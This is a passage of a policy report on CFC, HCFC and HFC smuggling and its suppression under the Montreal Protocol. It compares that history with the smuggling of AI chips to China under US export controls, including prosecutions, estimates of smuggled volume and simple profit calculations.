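| Europe, a year, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 | Industry analysts |
| World, 1995 | 16,000–38,000 | Governments and industry, cited by Brack and Hayman |

Dehon's method is the easiest to check. The company had about a third of the European market, so it could estimate total sales from its own. For 1995 it put them at 14,000 tonnes. It then subtracted the legal supply, which consisted of 5,000 tonnes from storage and 1,000 from recycling:

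14,000 − 5,000 − 1,000 = 8,000 tonnes smuggled

A small error in Dehon's market share would change the result a lot. If its share was 30%, total sales were about 15,600 tonnes and smugglers supplied 9,600. If it was 37%, they supplied about 6,600. Hidden stockpiles would also lower the figure, and there is some evidence of them. Austria's CFC imports doubled to 1,518 tonnes in 1994, apparently because companies were stockpiling CFCs to sell in the European Union after Austria joined.

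Companies that made substitutes were losing sales to smugglers and wanted governments to act, so they had a reason to give high estimates of the smuggling. A British official told Schoon that there probably was smuggling, "but it's not as big as they make out".

The highest estimate of worldwide smuggling is often quoted as a share of legal trade. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, an industry briefing, says smugglers moved up to 38,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, equal to 20% of legal trade. Brack and Hayman say the same tonnage was 15% of world consumption.

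The 20% seems to belong with a smaller estimate of 20,000 tonnes. In *Unfinished Business*, their 2001 report for the Environmental Investigation Agency, Clark and Newman put that tonnage at just over 12% of world production and add that other estimates put the illegal share of all trade in these chemicals at about 20%. Brack, Saunders and colleagues (2006) repeat both percentages in *ODS Tracking* and trace the 20,000 tonnes to calculations in a UNEP document and a 1997 paper by Brack.

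Countries reported producing about 160,000 tonnes of CFCs and importing 88,000 in 1997, though trade may have been larger in 1995. Smuggling of 20,000 tonnes would equal 12% of that production or 23% of those imports, close to the percentages Clark and Newman give. Smuggling of 38,000 tonnes would equal 43% of imports.

Later accounts added to the confusion over the numbers. Saoshiro, in *Black market CFCs move South*, describes 20,000 tons as 20% of world production. By 2012 the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* was giving a figure of 40,000 tonnes a year for the late 1990s, even though the agency itself reported that smuggling into the United States and Europe had declined by then.

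The range of 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes may just be the American and European estimates added together, since the lowest of each total 15,500 tonnes and the highest total 38,000. A world trade of around 20,000 tonnes seems the safer estimate, but the true figure could easily have been around 30,000.

### The shift to developing countries

Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption from July 1999, and smugglers soon began to supply them too. Clark and Newman estimate that 880 tonnes, or 12% of Indian consumption, entered India illegally between early 1999 and March 2000, mostly through its neighbours. Brack and colleagues give almost the same tonnage but put it at 20% of consumption, which would mean India used about 4,500 tonnes a year rather than about 7,300.

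Traders smuggled CFCs into India, which made plenty of its own, partly because India protected its producers with a 54% import tax while Nepal charged only 5%. They shipped CFCs through Indian ports to Nepal under customs seal, as a transit agreement allowed, then carried the cylinders back across the border in small loads, often on handcarts. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes when it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Much of the gas came from European factories that could still legally make CFCs for developing countries.

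In some places smugglers sold CFC-12 under the name of its replacement, HFC-134a. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes one case in which HFC-134a cost $90 a cylinder and CFC-12 cost $40. The false label helped smugglers get the gas past customs and cheat customers, who might put it into equipment not designed for it.

In 2006, Brack and colleagues assumed that the illegal trade in CFCs was 10–20% of the legal trade, and so estimated that smugglers were selling 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, worth $25 million to $60 million. The percentages came from seizures and market surveys in a few countries, and from seven Chinese dealers who told undercover investigators that together they exported more than 8,000 tonnes a year. The dealers may have exaggerated to win a customer.

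The study's "legitimate trade" also seems to mean world production, which was about 70,000 tonnes in 2004. Recorded imports that year were only 37,000 tonnes, and 10–20% of those would be 3,700 to 7,500 tonnes.

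## How CFC smuggling was suppressed

A CFC smuggler's expected profit depended on the selling price, the cost of buying and moving the gas, and the chance and cost of being caught. Police and customs officers made capture more likely. Permits made false papers harder to use, and plant closures in China and India made the gas harder to buy. As the old machines that needed CFCs wore out, the price smugglers could charge fell.

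### Operation Cool Breeze

The United States responded first, and in 1995 began combining the work of customs officers, the EPA, the FBI, the tax authority and federal prosecutors. The best-known result was Operation Cool Breeze in Miami, which by January 1999 had seized more than 1 million pounds of CFCs, won 17 convictions and recovered $5.4 million from overseas accounts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*.

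The seizures were small compared with the 20 million pounds that officials thought smugglers had brought in during 1996. Officials admitted in January 1997 to stopping only a fraction of the gas, the Associated Press reported. But investigators could still trace the money after the gas had been sold, because almost every smuggled cylinder evaded the federal tax on CFCs.

In a Connecticut case, three men pleaded guilty in March 2002 to smuggling 660 tons of CFCs, which they had hidden behind shell companies and bank accounts in the Bahamas and Antigua. They or their associates had imported another 1,100 tons without paying the tax. The men accepted prison terms of roughly six to eight years and gave up a $2 million mansion, according to the Department of Justice's *Smugglers of Ozone Depleting CFCs Plead Guilty* (2002). By then American courts had convicted 114 people of smuggling CFCs and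 imposed over 56 years in prison and $67 million in fines and restitution. The average was about six months and $590,000 each, so the Connecticut sentences were unusually long.

The three men admitted to more than $6 million in undeclared income. That is about $1.70 a pound if it came from all 1,760 tons, or about $4.55 if it came only from the 660 tons. Both are well below the $10 to $17 a pound that a container could earn at street prices. Middlemen and buyers presumably took much of the difference, and the men may have earned more than they admitted. For a smuggler making $1.70 a pound, a 17% chance of a $10-a-pound penalty would have cancelled the expected profit. Policing may therefore have deterred more people than the street prices suggest.

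Enforcement in Miami also moved the trade elsewhere. By January 1997 the head of the customs service, George Weise, was seeing "a dramatic shift" from Miami to the Mexican border, according to the Los Angeles Times. Keith Prager, a customs agent in Miami, told The Christian Science Monitor that officers had taught smugglers to "try it someplace else". Smugglers tried rural Texas, the Canadian border and developing countries. A taco stand in Tijuana sold one-pound cans of CFC-12 that customers could carry back across the border in a pocket.

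Displacing the trade still did some good, because a smuggler who had to bring a container's worth of gas over land in small loads needed more drivers and took more risks. But smugglers who sent gas to developing countries faced customs officers with less training and equipment than those in Miami.

### A permit for every shipment

The original treaty made governments report their yearly trade in CFCs but didn't make them approve each shipment. In 1995 the parties decided to add a licensing system within two years. They adopted it in Montreal in September 1997, at the meeting where the Environmental Investigation Agency published the results of an undercover investigation. A Chinese supplier had offered its investigators, who were posing as European buyers, CFCs at $2 a kilogram with fake recycling certificates.

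Under the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Amendment (1997)*, every country that ratified had to license imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals by 1 January 2000 or within three months of the amendment taking effect there, whichever was later. Developing countries could wait until 2005 to license HCFCs. The rule covers recycled chemicals as well as new ones, so a trader could no longer avoid controls by calling new gas "used". The amendment also barred any country that still made a banned chemical for its own market after its deadline, as Russia recently had, from exporting recycled stocks of it, except for destruction.

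For example, a country might be allowed to consume 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 this year, and its government's ozone unit might give one importer a quota of 12 tonnes. The company imports 9 tonnes in spring. In autumn it applies for a permit to import 5 more, naming the exporter, the chemical and the port. The ozone unit refuses because only 3 tonnes of the quota remain. The company cuts its order to 3 tonnes and gets its permit, and the exporter gets an export permit from its own government. When the cylinders arrive, customs officers compare the import permit with the invoice, the shipping papers and the labels.

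The amendment doesn't require quotas, but UNEP OzonAction, the branch of UNEP that helps developing countries comply, says licensing works better with quotas. Without one, a government could approve every application and exceed its limit.

The permits simplified enforcement because officers at either end of the journey could seize any shipment that lacked one, without first proving where the gas was really going. Before the permits, in the mid-1990s, a Miami shipping agent had needed only a plausible foreign destination to avoid seizure.

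Countries were slow to set up the licensing system. By 2002, 59 parties to the amendment and 56 other countries had done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/36*. By 2008, the number of parties to the amendment with licensing had risen to 159, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XX/14*. Smugglers also adapted. In 2005 a sales manager in Ningbo told undercover investigators that the company had used up its export licence but could ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, a method the manager said it had used many times.

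### Comparing exports with imports

When the parties adopted the amendment, they also asked governments to let each other cross-check their trade records, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/8*. The calculation is simple:

unexplained trade = exports reported by the seller − imports recorded by the buyer

A UNEP study checked the CFCs that China, India and Singapore exported in 2004 to Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam and Iran against the buyers' records. Adraneda (2008) reported in *UNEP* that more than 4,000 tons were missing from those records. The missing amount included 51% of China's exports to those countries and 47% of India's.

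Some gaps have innocent causes. A ship that leaves in December may arrive in January, and a trader in Singapore may send a cargo on to a third country. But governments that looked into these gaps also found smuggling. Malaysia identified eight companies that had illegally imported over 1,000 tons in 2004, and Indonesia reviewed its licensing system after it could not account for a similar amount.

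This method works too late to stop a shipment. UNEP published its study of the 2004 trade in April 2008, long after the gas had gone into refrigerators and cars. To address this weakness, UNEP had launched an online version of a system called informal prior informed consent in 2006, which lets the exporting and importing governments check a shipment before it leaves. Each government lists its approved traders on a secure website. An official who receives an export application can ask a counterpart in the buying country whether the importer has a licence and enough quota, and can refuse the export if not. UNEP (2020) describes a Chinese official who queried an export to Thailand because the order was large, it involved a third party and Thailand had recently sent several requests.

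Transit countries can also use the system. In February 2024 Georgia's ozone office asked its Armenian counterpart about 13.5 tonnes of HFCs being shipped from the United States to an Armenian company. The company had shown Georgian officials the wrong document and had neither a quota nor a licence, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information on illegal trade in and production and consumption of controlled substances* (2024). Within four days it obtained a licence, which Armenia confirmed was valid, so the check brought the company into the licensing system but did not keep any HFCs off the market.

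Officials used the system to check 250,465 tonnes of chemicals in 2023 and 2024 and rejected only 1,895 tonnes. UNEP received no report of the outcome for another 42% of the total. By October 2025, 112 countries and the European Union had registered, but the United States and Britain had not.

The system doesn't deserve much credit for ending CFC smuggling. Before 2020, officials made only about 100 queries a year, and legal CFC production for most uses had stopped everywhere by 2010. The parties never adopted most of the stronger measures proposed in a 2006 study, such as a central office to compare every export with the matching import. In July 2026 they were still discussing how to strengthen licensing, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations.

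### Testing the cylinders

Permits don't help if the chemical in the cylinder differs from the one on the label. The Multilateral Fund has paid for much of the work of detecting mislabeled chemicals in developing countries, where UNEP trains customs officers and supplies hand-held refrigerant identifiers. These devices measure which infrared wavelengths a small sample of gas absorbs, so an officer can identify the gas at the dock without sending the cylinder to a laboratory.

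The officer still has to test the right cylinder. In 2003 Philippine customs seized two containers holding 31 tonnes of CFC-12 labelled as HCFC-22. The smugglers had put a layer of genuine HCFC-22 just inside the doors. A dealer in Singapore offered investigators the same arrangement that year and proposed to shrink-wrap the front cylinders to discourage anyone from moving them.

China's customs service proposed Project Sky-Hole Patching, a joint operation for Asia and the Pacific, in April 2006, and 21 customs administrations took part. An officer who saw a suspicious export was supposed to warn the destination country. By February 2012, the participants had reported 46 seizures of ozone-depleting chemicals, totalling 796 tonnes, according to customs slides titled *Project Sky-Hole-Patching* (2012). They had sent only seven export warnings about these chemicals in more than five years, so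 most of the seizures must have come from other checks.

A worldwide version ran for six months in 2010, involving 81 countries and covering 275 ports and other checkpoints. The World Customs Organization's *Joint WCO/UNEP operation nets large haul of ozone depleting substances* (2010) reports seizures of more than 108 tonnes, but the slides, which are later, give 64 tonnes. In the Gambia, officers found CFC cylinders together with two tonnes of cocaine.

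The Asian operation seized an average of about 145 tonnes a year. When the operation began, the worldwide illegal trade in CFCs was perhaps 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, so the seizures were about 1–2% of the trade. Smugglers could have treated losses on that scale as an ordinary business cost. The training and the contacts between customs services probably mattered more, but their effects are hard to measure.

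### Fewer machines that needed CFCs

In the mid-1990s, 80 million American cars used CFC-12. If owners scrapped 8% of them a year, fewer than 40 million would have remained after nine years, even if nobody converted any to another refrigerant.

The option of converting a car to the substitute also limited what smugglers could charge. In 1997 the Justice Department put the cost of conversion at up to $300. A driver who paid $150 for a refill every two and a half years would recover that by avoiding two refills, or just one if scarcity pushed the price to $300. Seizures could therefore reduce demand as well as supply, by making refills more expensive. Conversely, Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, said that cheap smuggled gas was delaying the switch to the substitute.

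European governments went further than the American one and banned the sale and use of CFCs, with a few exceptions, from around 2000, so garages could no longer pass off smuggled CFC-12 as old stock. The Environmental Investigation Agency credits these rules with greatly shrinking the European black market.

Demand lasted longer in Asia. UNEP's study attributed this to long-lived equipment, imports of used car air conditioners and the high cost of substitutes. In the United States the replacement gas was often cheaper than CFC-12, but in many Asian markets CFC-12 remained cheaper as long as Chinese and Indian plants could legally make it. Those plants closed in stages up to 2010, which gradually removed that price advantage.

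### Which measures did most?

The smuggler's profit formula gives a rough idea of how the measures compare. In the earlier example, a smuggler buys a container of CFCs for $2 a pound, spends 50 cents a pound on transport, sells it for $13 a pound and has a 2.5% chance of being caught. The changes to these figures are invented.

| Change | Expected profit per pound ($) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.93 |
| Chance of capture rises to 10% | 8.20 |
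| Transport and false papers cost $2 | 8.43 |
| Price at the source rises to $5 | 6.93 |
| Selling price falls to $5 | 2.13 |
| All four | −3.50 |

On these figures, the changes together turn a large profit into a loss, though no single change ends the trade. The fall in the selling price has the largest effect because smugglers' costs were so low to begin with. The formula leaves out the risk of prison, so it probably understates the effect of policing.

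The Environmental Investigation Agency says that smuggling into the United States and Europe was already declining by the late 1990s. Licences became compulsory only in 2000, and the Multilateral Fund agreed only in 1999 to pay for closing China's CFC plants, so neither can explain much of that early decline. In the United States, the likely causes are prosecutions and the ageing of the car fleet.

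Punishment did less to suppress smuggling in Europe. The first such case to reach a court in the EU was against the director of Taifun, the German company that had imported 1,015 tonnes of CFCs and halons from China. In 2001 he received a suspended sentence and a fine worth €230,000, or about 23 euro cents per kilogram. CFC-12 had sold in Europe for $33 a kilogram more than it cost in China. A fine that small could hardly have deterred anyone, so the ban on use and the falling number of old machines probably did more to reduce smuggling.

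In Asia, thousands of tons of CFCs were still going missing in 2004, more than four years after the first licensing deadline. The illegal trade seems to have shrunk only as the CFC plants closed. Governments have reported 42 illegal shipments of CFC-12 since 2002, totalling 341 tonnes, though many seizures go unreported. But the deadlines that closed the plants also made refrigerator factories and repair shops give up CFCs, so it is impossible to separate the effect of lower supply from that of lower demand.

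Black-market prices could help show what suppressed CFC smuggling. They should have risen if the main cause was policing and plant closures, which made the gas scarcer, and fallen if it was declining demand. But the American prices that most accounts quote come from 1995 to 1997, before most of these measures took effect. Based on the available evidence, the end of legal production and the disappearance of old equipment probably reduced smuggling most over the long run, while police work reduced it most in the first few years in the United States.

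### HCFC-22

Smuggling returned when governments restricted the next group of chemicals. The United States limited imports of the refrigerant HCFC-22 by giving companies allowances, and importing it without one was a crime. Between June and August 2007, Brendan Clery of Miami imported 20,460 cylinders, about 17 containers' worth, without an allowance. He pleaded guilty in April 2011, according to U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *Miami man pleads guilty to illegal refrigerant smuggling operation* (2011), and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison that summer.

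His gas was worth $1.4 million, or about $2.35 a pound, far less than CFC-12 had sold for in the 1990s. Smugglers made up for the low price with volume. Another Miami businessman, Jorge Murrillo, was sentenced to 15 months in prison for importing more than 680,000 pounds from China, according to the Miami Herald's *A Miami man imprisoned for illegally importing $1.5 million worth of AC*.

US agencies investigated such cases in Operation Catch-22, a successor to Cool Breeze. They also pursued buyers. In 2010 a court ordered Mar-Cone Appliance Parts to pay more than $1 million for buying and reselling 101 tonnes of illegal HCFC-22 worth about $850,000. A penalty larger than the value of the goods gives dealers a reason to check where cheap gas comes from.

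HCFCs are still legal in developing countries, but some dealers there already work outside the rules. *Cold play* (Ngwenya, August 2026) describes buying a cylinder of HCFC-22 with cash from an unregistered dealer in the South African port of Durban.

### HFCs in Europe and the United States

The European Union began cutting the supply of HFCs in 2015, four years before the Kigali Amendment required it. In 2018 it reduced the supply by 37%, and prices rose to 6–13 times their original level. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that illegal trade in 2021 equaled 20–30% of legal trade.

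The quotas count each gas by its effect on the climate. A tonne of R-404A, a blend used in commercial refrigeration, warms the climate as much as 3,922 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A legal importer therefore needs almost three times as much quota for it as for a tonne of HFC-134a, which makes R-404A especially attractive to smugglers.

One of the main methods of HFC smugglers resembles the false re-exports of the 1990s. Under a customs procedure called T1, goods can cross the EU to their destination before anyone pays duty on them. In 2023 Italian officials investigated 45.75 tonnes of HFCs that had supposedly travelled from Turkey through Italy to Germany. The cargo never reached the German customs office, and its papers carried a fake German stamp.

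European penalties for smuggling HFCs were again often low. In 2020 a representative of Koura, which makes HFCs, estimated that a smuggler could earn €200,000 from a single shipment and be fined as little as €5,000.

The United States set up a task force on HFC smuggling in 2021, before its own large cuts began. In its first year the task force stopped imports equivalent to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Officials usually turned the gas away at the border. In March 2022, for example, an importer without allowances re-exported 25.2 tonnes of R-410A, a common air-conditioning blend, that had arrived from China. Turning gas away is quicker than prosecuting the importer, but the importer keeps the gas and can try to sell it elsewhere. The EPA has also cancelled allowances to import HFCs equivalent to over 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide because it suspected companies of breaking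 the rules. This may worry an established importer more than losing one shipment, because it reduces the company's future legal business.

### Cases from 2024 to 2026

Governments reported 321 new cases of illegal trade between April 2025 and April 2026, involving more than 751 tonnes of chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026). That brought the total since 2002 to 1,107. Eleven countries reported more than 80% of these cases, led by Bulgaria with 239, the United States with 166 and Poland with 164. China has reported only 16. Reporting is voluntary, so a high count may reflect diligent officers as well as widespread smuggling.

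Ordinary customs work produced most of the discoveries. Random checks led to 253, document inspections to 188 and physical inspections to 157. Governments mentioned tip-offs in 25 cases, refrigerant identifiers in 13 and the prior-consent system in one. In 397 other cases they gave little or no information about the method, so the newer tools may have helped more often than was recorded.

Fines vary widely. One industrial country fined a smuggler $40,000 for 22.9 tonnes of falsely labelled HCFC-22, or $1.75 a kilogram. Clery's gas was worth about $5 a kilogram in 2007. A fine that low costs a smuggler less than obeying the law, unless officers also confiscate the goods.

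The World Customs Organization now runs a yearly operation, Demeter, against illegal waste and refrigerants. Officers seized about 345 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances and HFCs in 2024, according to UNEP (2025). The World Customs Organization's *Rise of illicit trade in plastic and e-waste reported* (2026) gives a total of 168 tonnes for 2025. The drop could mean less smuggling or better hiding. Hong Kong officers found 13.8 tonnes in a cargo declared as wooden flooring. On 7 August 2026 Greek officers found 1,000 cylinders of R-404A under plasterboard in a Turkish lorry and valued the load at €884,400, according to AlphaTV's *ΑΑΔΕ* (2026).

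Smugglers can also find suppliers more easily than in the 1990s. For Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, published in November 2026, reporters posed as buyers and contacted 65 companies on Alibaba and Made-in-China. About 80% of those that replied were willing to sell disposable cylinders, which are banned in Europe. Companies in Britain have paid £4.4 million in penalties over seven years, but the reporters found that customs officers there still could not see importers' remaining quotas in real time. In June 2026 the US trade press warned of a related fraud, in which illegal refrigerants are packaged to imitate trusted brands (Gray, *HVAC Industry Warns of Counterfeit Refrigerants Entering U.S. Supply Chain*).

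Legal sales can stay within the limit even when smuggling pushes total sales above it. *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026) reports that legal sales of HFCs in the EU in 2025 were 2% below the limit. If smugglers still added 20–30% to legal sales, as in 2021, total sales would have been 18–27% above the limit. The EU tightened its rules in 2024, so the illegal share may have fallen, but Italy alone has seized over 800 tonnes of HFCs since 2019.

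## AI chip smuggling under today's export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a black market supplies some of the chips that Chinese companies can't buy legally. These restrictions are harder to enforce than a treaty because they are only one country's export law. Under the ozone treaty, the buyer's government had also promised to stop illegal imports. China has made no such promise, although it now limits some chip imports for its own reasons.

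### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the limits.

Since November 2023, exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies have required a licence wherever the companies operate, so they can't avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary. Later changes made this unclear, and BIS had to confirm it on 31 May 2026, according to Wise in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. But the rule covers only exports. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington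 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that companies can therefore sell AI chips within the United States to a Chinese firm's American affiliate without a licence.

In January 2026, the United States relaxed its rules on exporting Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review exports of such chips case by case, which previously faced a presumption of refusal. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, get the chips tested in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are still restricted.

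It is hard to tell how many H200s have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Beijing then delayed the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August and that Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

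Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the H100's current price of $27,000 to $40,000, that would be 60,000 to 90,000 chips. The same article reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. At those prices, they would be worth at least $16 billion, so either Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or the count is too high.

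Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. On 19 November 2026 a new rule began to require licences for chips going into data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, that is

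989 × 16 = 15,824

and the threshold is therefore about 758 H100s. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of more than 16. At full speed, 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's ceiling for a training run, in about 15 days. The American rule would make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough chips to build a frontier model, but it is far too loose to enforce a limit like the draft's.

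The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear diversion through them. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Biden administration issued that system in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it four months later. Chip sellers have faced rules that changed direction several times in two years, whereas the ozone treaty gave factory owners years of notice before a deadline.

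### Charges and guilty pleas

American prosecutors describe much the same pattern in most of their cases. A front company orders the chips, false papers name it as the user, and the hardware goes on to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases. CFC smugglers similarly declared, falsely, that their cargo was bound for a developing country.

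| Case | Value of the hardware ($ million) | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, March 2026 | About 2,500 bought, of which at least 510 allegedly diverted within weeks | Three people charged; one has pleaded guilty |
| California, October 2026 | More than 300 | One company owner charged |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2025 | At least 160 exported or attempted | The owner and the company pleaded guilty |
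| Order through Thailand, 2023–24 | About 170, attempted | Three people charged |
| California, August 2025 | Tens of millions | Two people charged |

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the end user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they have not said how much of the rest did.

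According to the indictment, in August 2025 the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to fool the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to deceive a US government inspector. The replicas served the same purpose as the genuine HCFC-22 cylinders that hid smuggled CFCs in the Philippines, and an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can be fooled by either.

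Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Of his two co-defendants, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and the other was still a fugitive in March. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

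A week before Sun's plea, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on a three-count indictment. No court has yet tested the accusations in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after receiving more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that prosecutors also charged two other men, one of them the head of a Chinese technology company's American subsidiary.

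Sellers can sometimes stop a deal before anything ships. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an attempt to send chips to China through Thailand. The buyers tried to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, but the purchase seems to have collapsed by February 2024. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted federal investigators.

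In these five cases, two people and one company have pleaded guilty. American courts had convicted 114 people of smuggling CFCs by 2002, but those prosecutions had been under way for much longer than the chip prosecutions have been.

### When the law stops at the border

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over AI chips, including a manager at Nvidia. Breaking American export rules is reportedly not a crime in itself in Taiwan, and most countries treat foreign export laws the same way. Taiwanese prosecutors can still act, but they have to prove that someone broke a Taiwanese law, such as the permit rules for strategic technology or the laws against false documents.

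If moving a chip without permission were a crime in 60 member countries of a compute agreement but only a paperwork offence in the 61st, smugglers would base their companies in the 61st. Suspects there could also avoid extradition, which usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries. The agreement would therefore have to require every member to pass a similar criminal law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons.

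Even then, penalties could differ as widely as they did for CFC smuggling. Governments might have to agree on a minimum penalty tied to the value of the chips.

### How many chips?

The best-known estimate comes from CNAS, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of the range is at least thirty times the bottom because the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

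Later evidence makes the bottom of that range look too low, at least for 2025. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It found sellers asking around $489,000 for a set of eight B200s, about 50% more than in the United States. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,400 chips, a rate of about 65,000 a year. If each B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, that equals about 150,000 H100s a year, close to CNAS's median for 2024.

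The Super Micro indictment provides a second check. A 50% markup implies an American price of about $326,000 for eight chips. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 12,500 chips, more than CNAS's lowest estimate for a year. If they were all H100s, they could reach the draft agreement's training ceiling in under a day at full speed. The newspaper's $1 billion may include some of these servers, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

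Neither check is very reliable. The newspaper relied partly on sales contracts and people in the trade, and prosecutors have not yet proved their figures at trial. In December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive how many chips had gone to one suspected buyer, but McGuire says the answers were evasive.

Analysts estimated that Nvidia legally sold about a million H20s, a slower chip made for China, in 2024. CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is 14% of that number. But an H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second, 15% as many as an H100, so the million H20s had the capacity of about 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were H100s, they added almost as much computing power as the legal sales did.

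Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2024. China's share of roughly 10% would put its total at around 500,000.

| Chips smuggled in 2024, counted as H100s | Share of 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 140,000 | 28% |
| 300,000 | 60% |

If the 500,000 leaves out smuggled chips, the middle figure falls to 22%. Even so, smuggling may have supplied a fifth or more of China's AI computing power at that time. The smuggled share is probably smaller now if Chinese companies have received many of their licensed H200s or bought more Chinese chips.

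### What a smuggled server earns

Black-market premiums seem to have fallen. Reuters reported in June 2023 that Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, was selling in Shenzhen for about $20,000, twice the usual price. By 2025 the markup on B200s was about 50%. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but a lower premium would fit a market with more suppliers.

The profit formula for CFC smugglers also applies to chips. A smuggler can buy eight B200s for $326,000 and sell them for $489,000. The example below assumes $10,000 for transport and false papers. A smuggler who is caught loses the sale and may be fined. American regulators can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $978,000 in this example.

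| Chance of being caught | Expected profit if the smuggler only loses the server ($) | Expected profit with the fine as well ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 141,000 | 116,000 |
| 10% | 104,000 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 55,000 | −140,000 |

With the fine, a 10.4% chance of capture removes a chip smuggler's expected profit. Customs officers would have had to catch about half of all CFC containers to make CFC smuggling unprofitable. The threshold is lower for chips because a chip smuggler has to risk $336,000 to receive $489,000, while a CFC smuggler could sell gas for five to eight times what it cost to buy and ship.

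That should make chip smuggling easier to deter, but only if the government can collect the fine. A shell company in another country may have no assets by the time investigators find it. If smugglers lose only the hardware, officers would need to catch 31% of it to deter them. The formula also leaves out prison, though conspiring to break American export controls carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

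Large orders require a lot of money up front, and the money trail helps investigators, as it did in the CFC cases. Someone had to finance $510 million worth of servers before selling them, and wire transfers left a record of the Hao Global money.

When approved Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, they have less reason to pay a premium for smuggled ones, and smugglers may concentrate on Blackwell chips. But the United States charges a 25% tariff on the licensed chips, which pass through the country on their way from Taiwan to China. If Nvidia adds the tariff to the price, smugglers can undercut legal sellers, as CFC smugglers did when the United States taxed CFCs.

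### Servers compared with CFCs

An eight-chip B200 server weighs roughly 140 kg, so it is worth about $3,500 a kilogram at the black-market price. CFC-12 sold for $13 to $20 a pound in 1997, or $29 to $44 a kilogram. Without adjusting for inflation, the server is worth about 80 to 120 times as much by weight. One server sold for about as much as a container of 18 tons of CFCs at the lower price.

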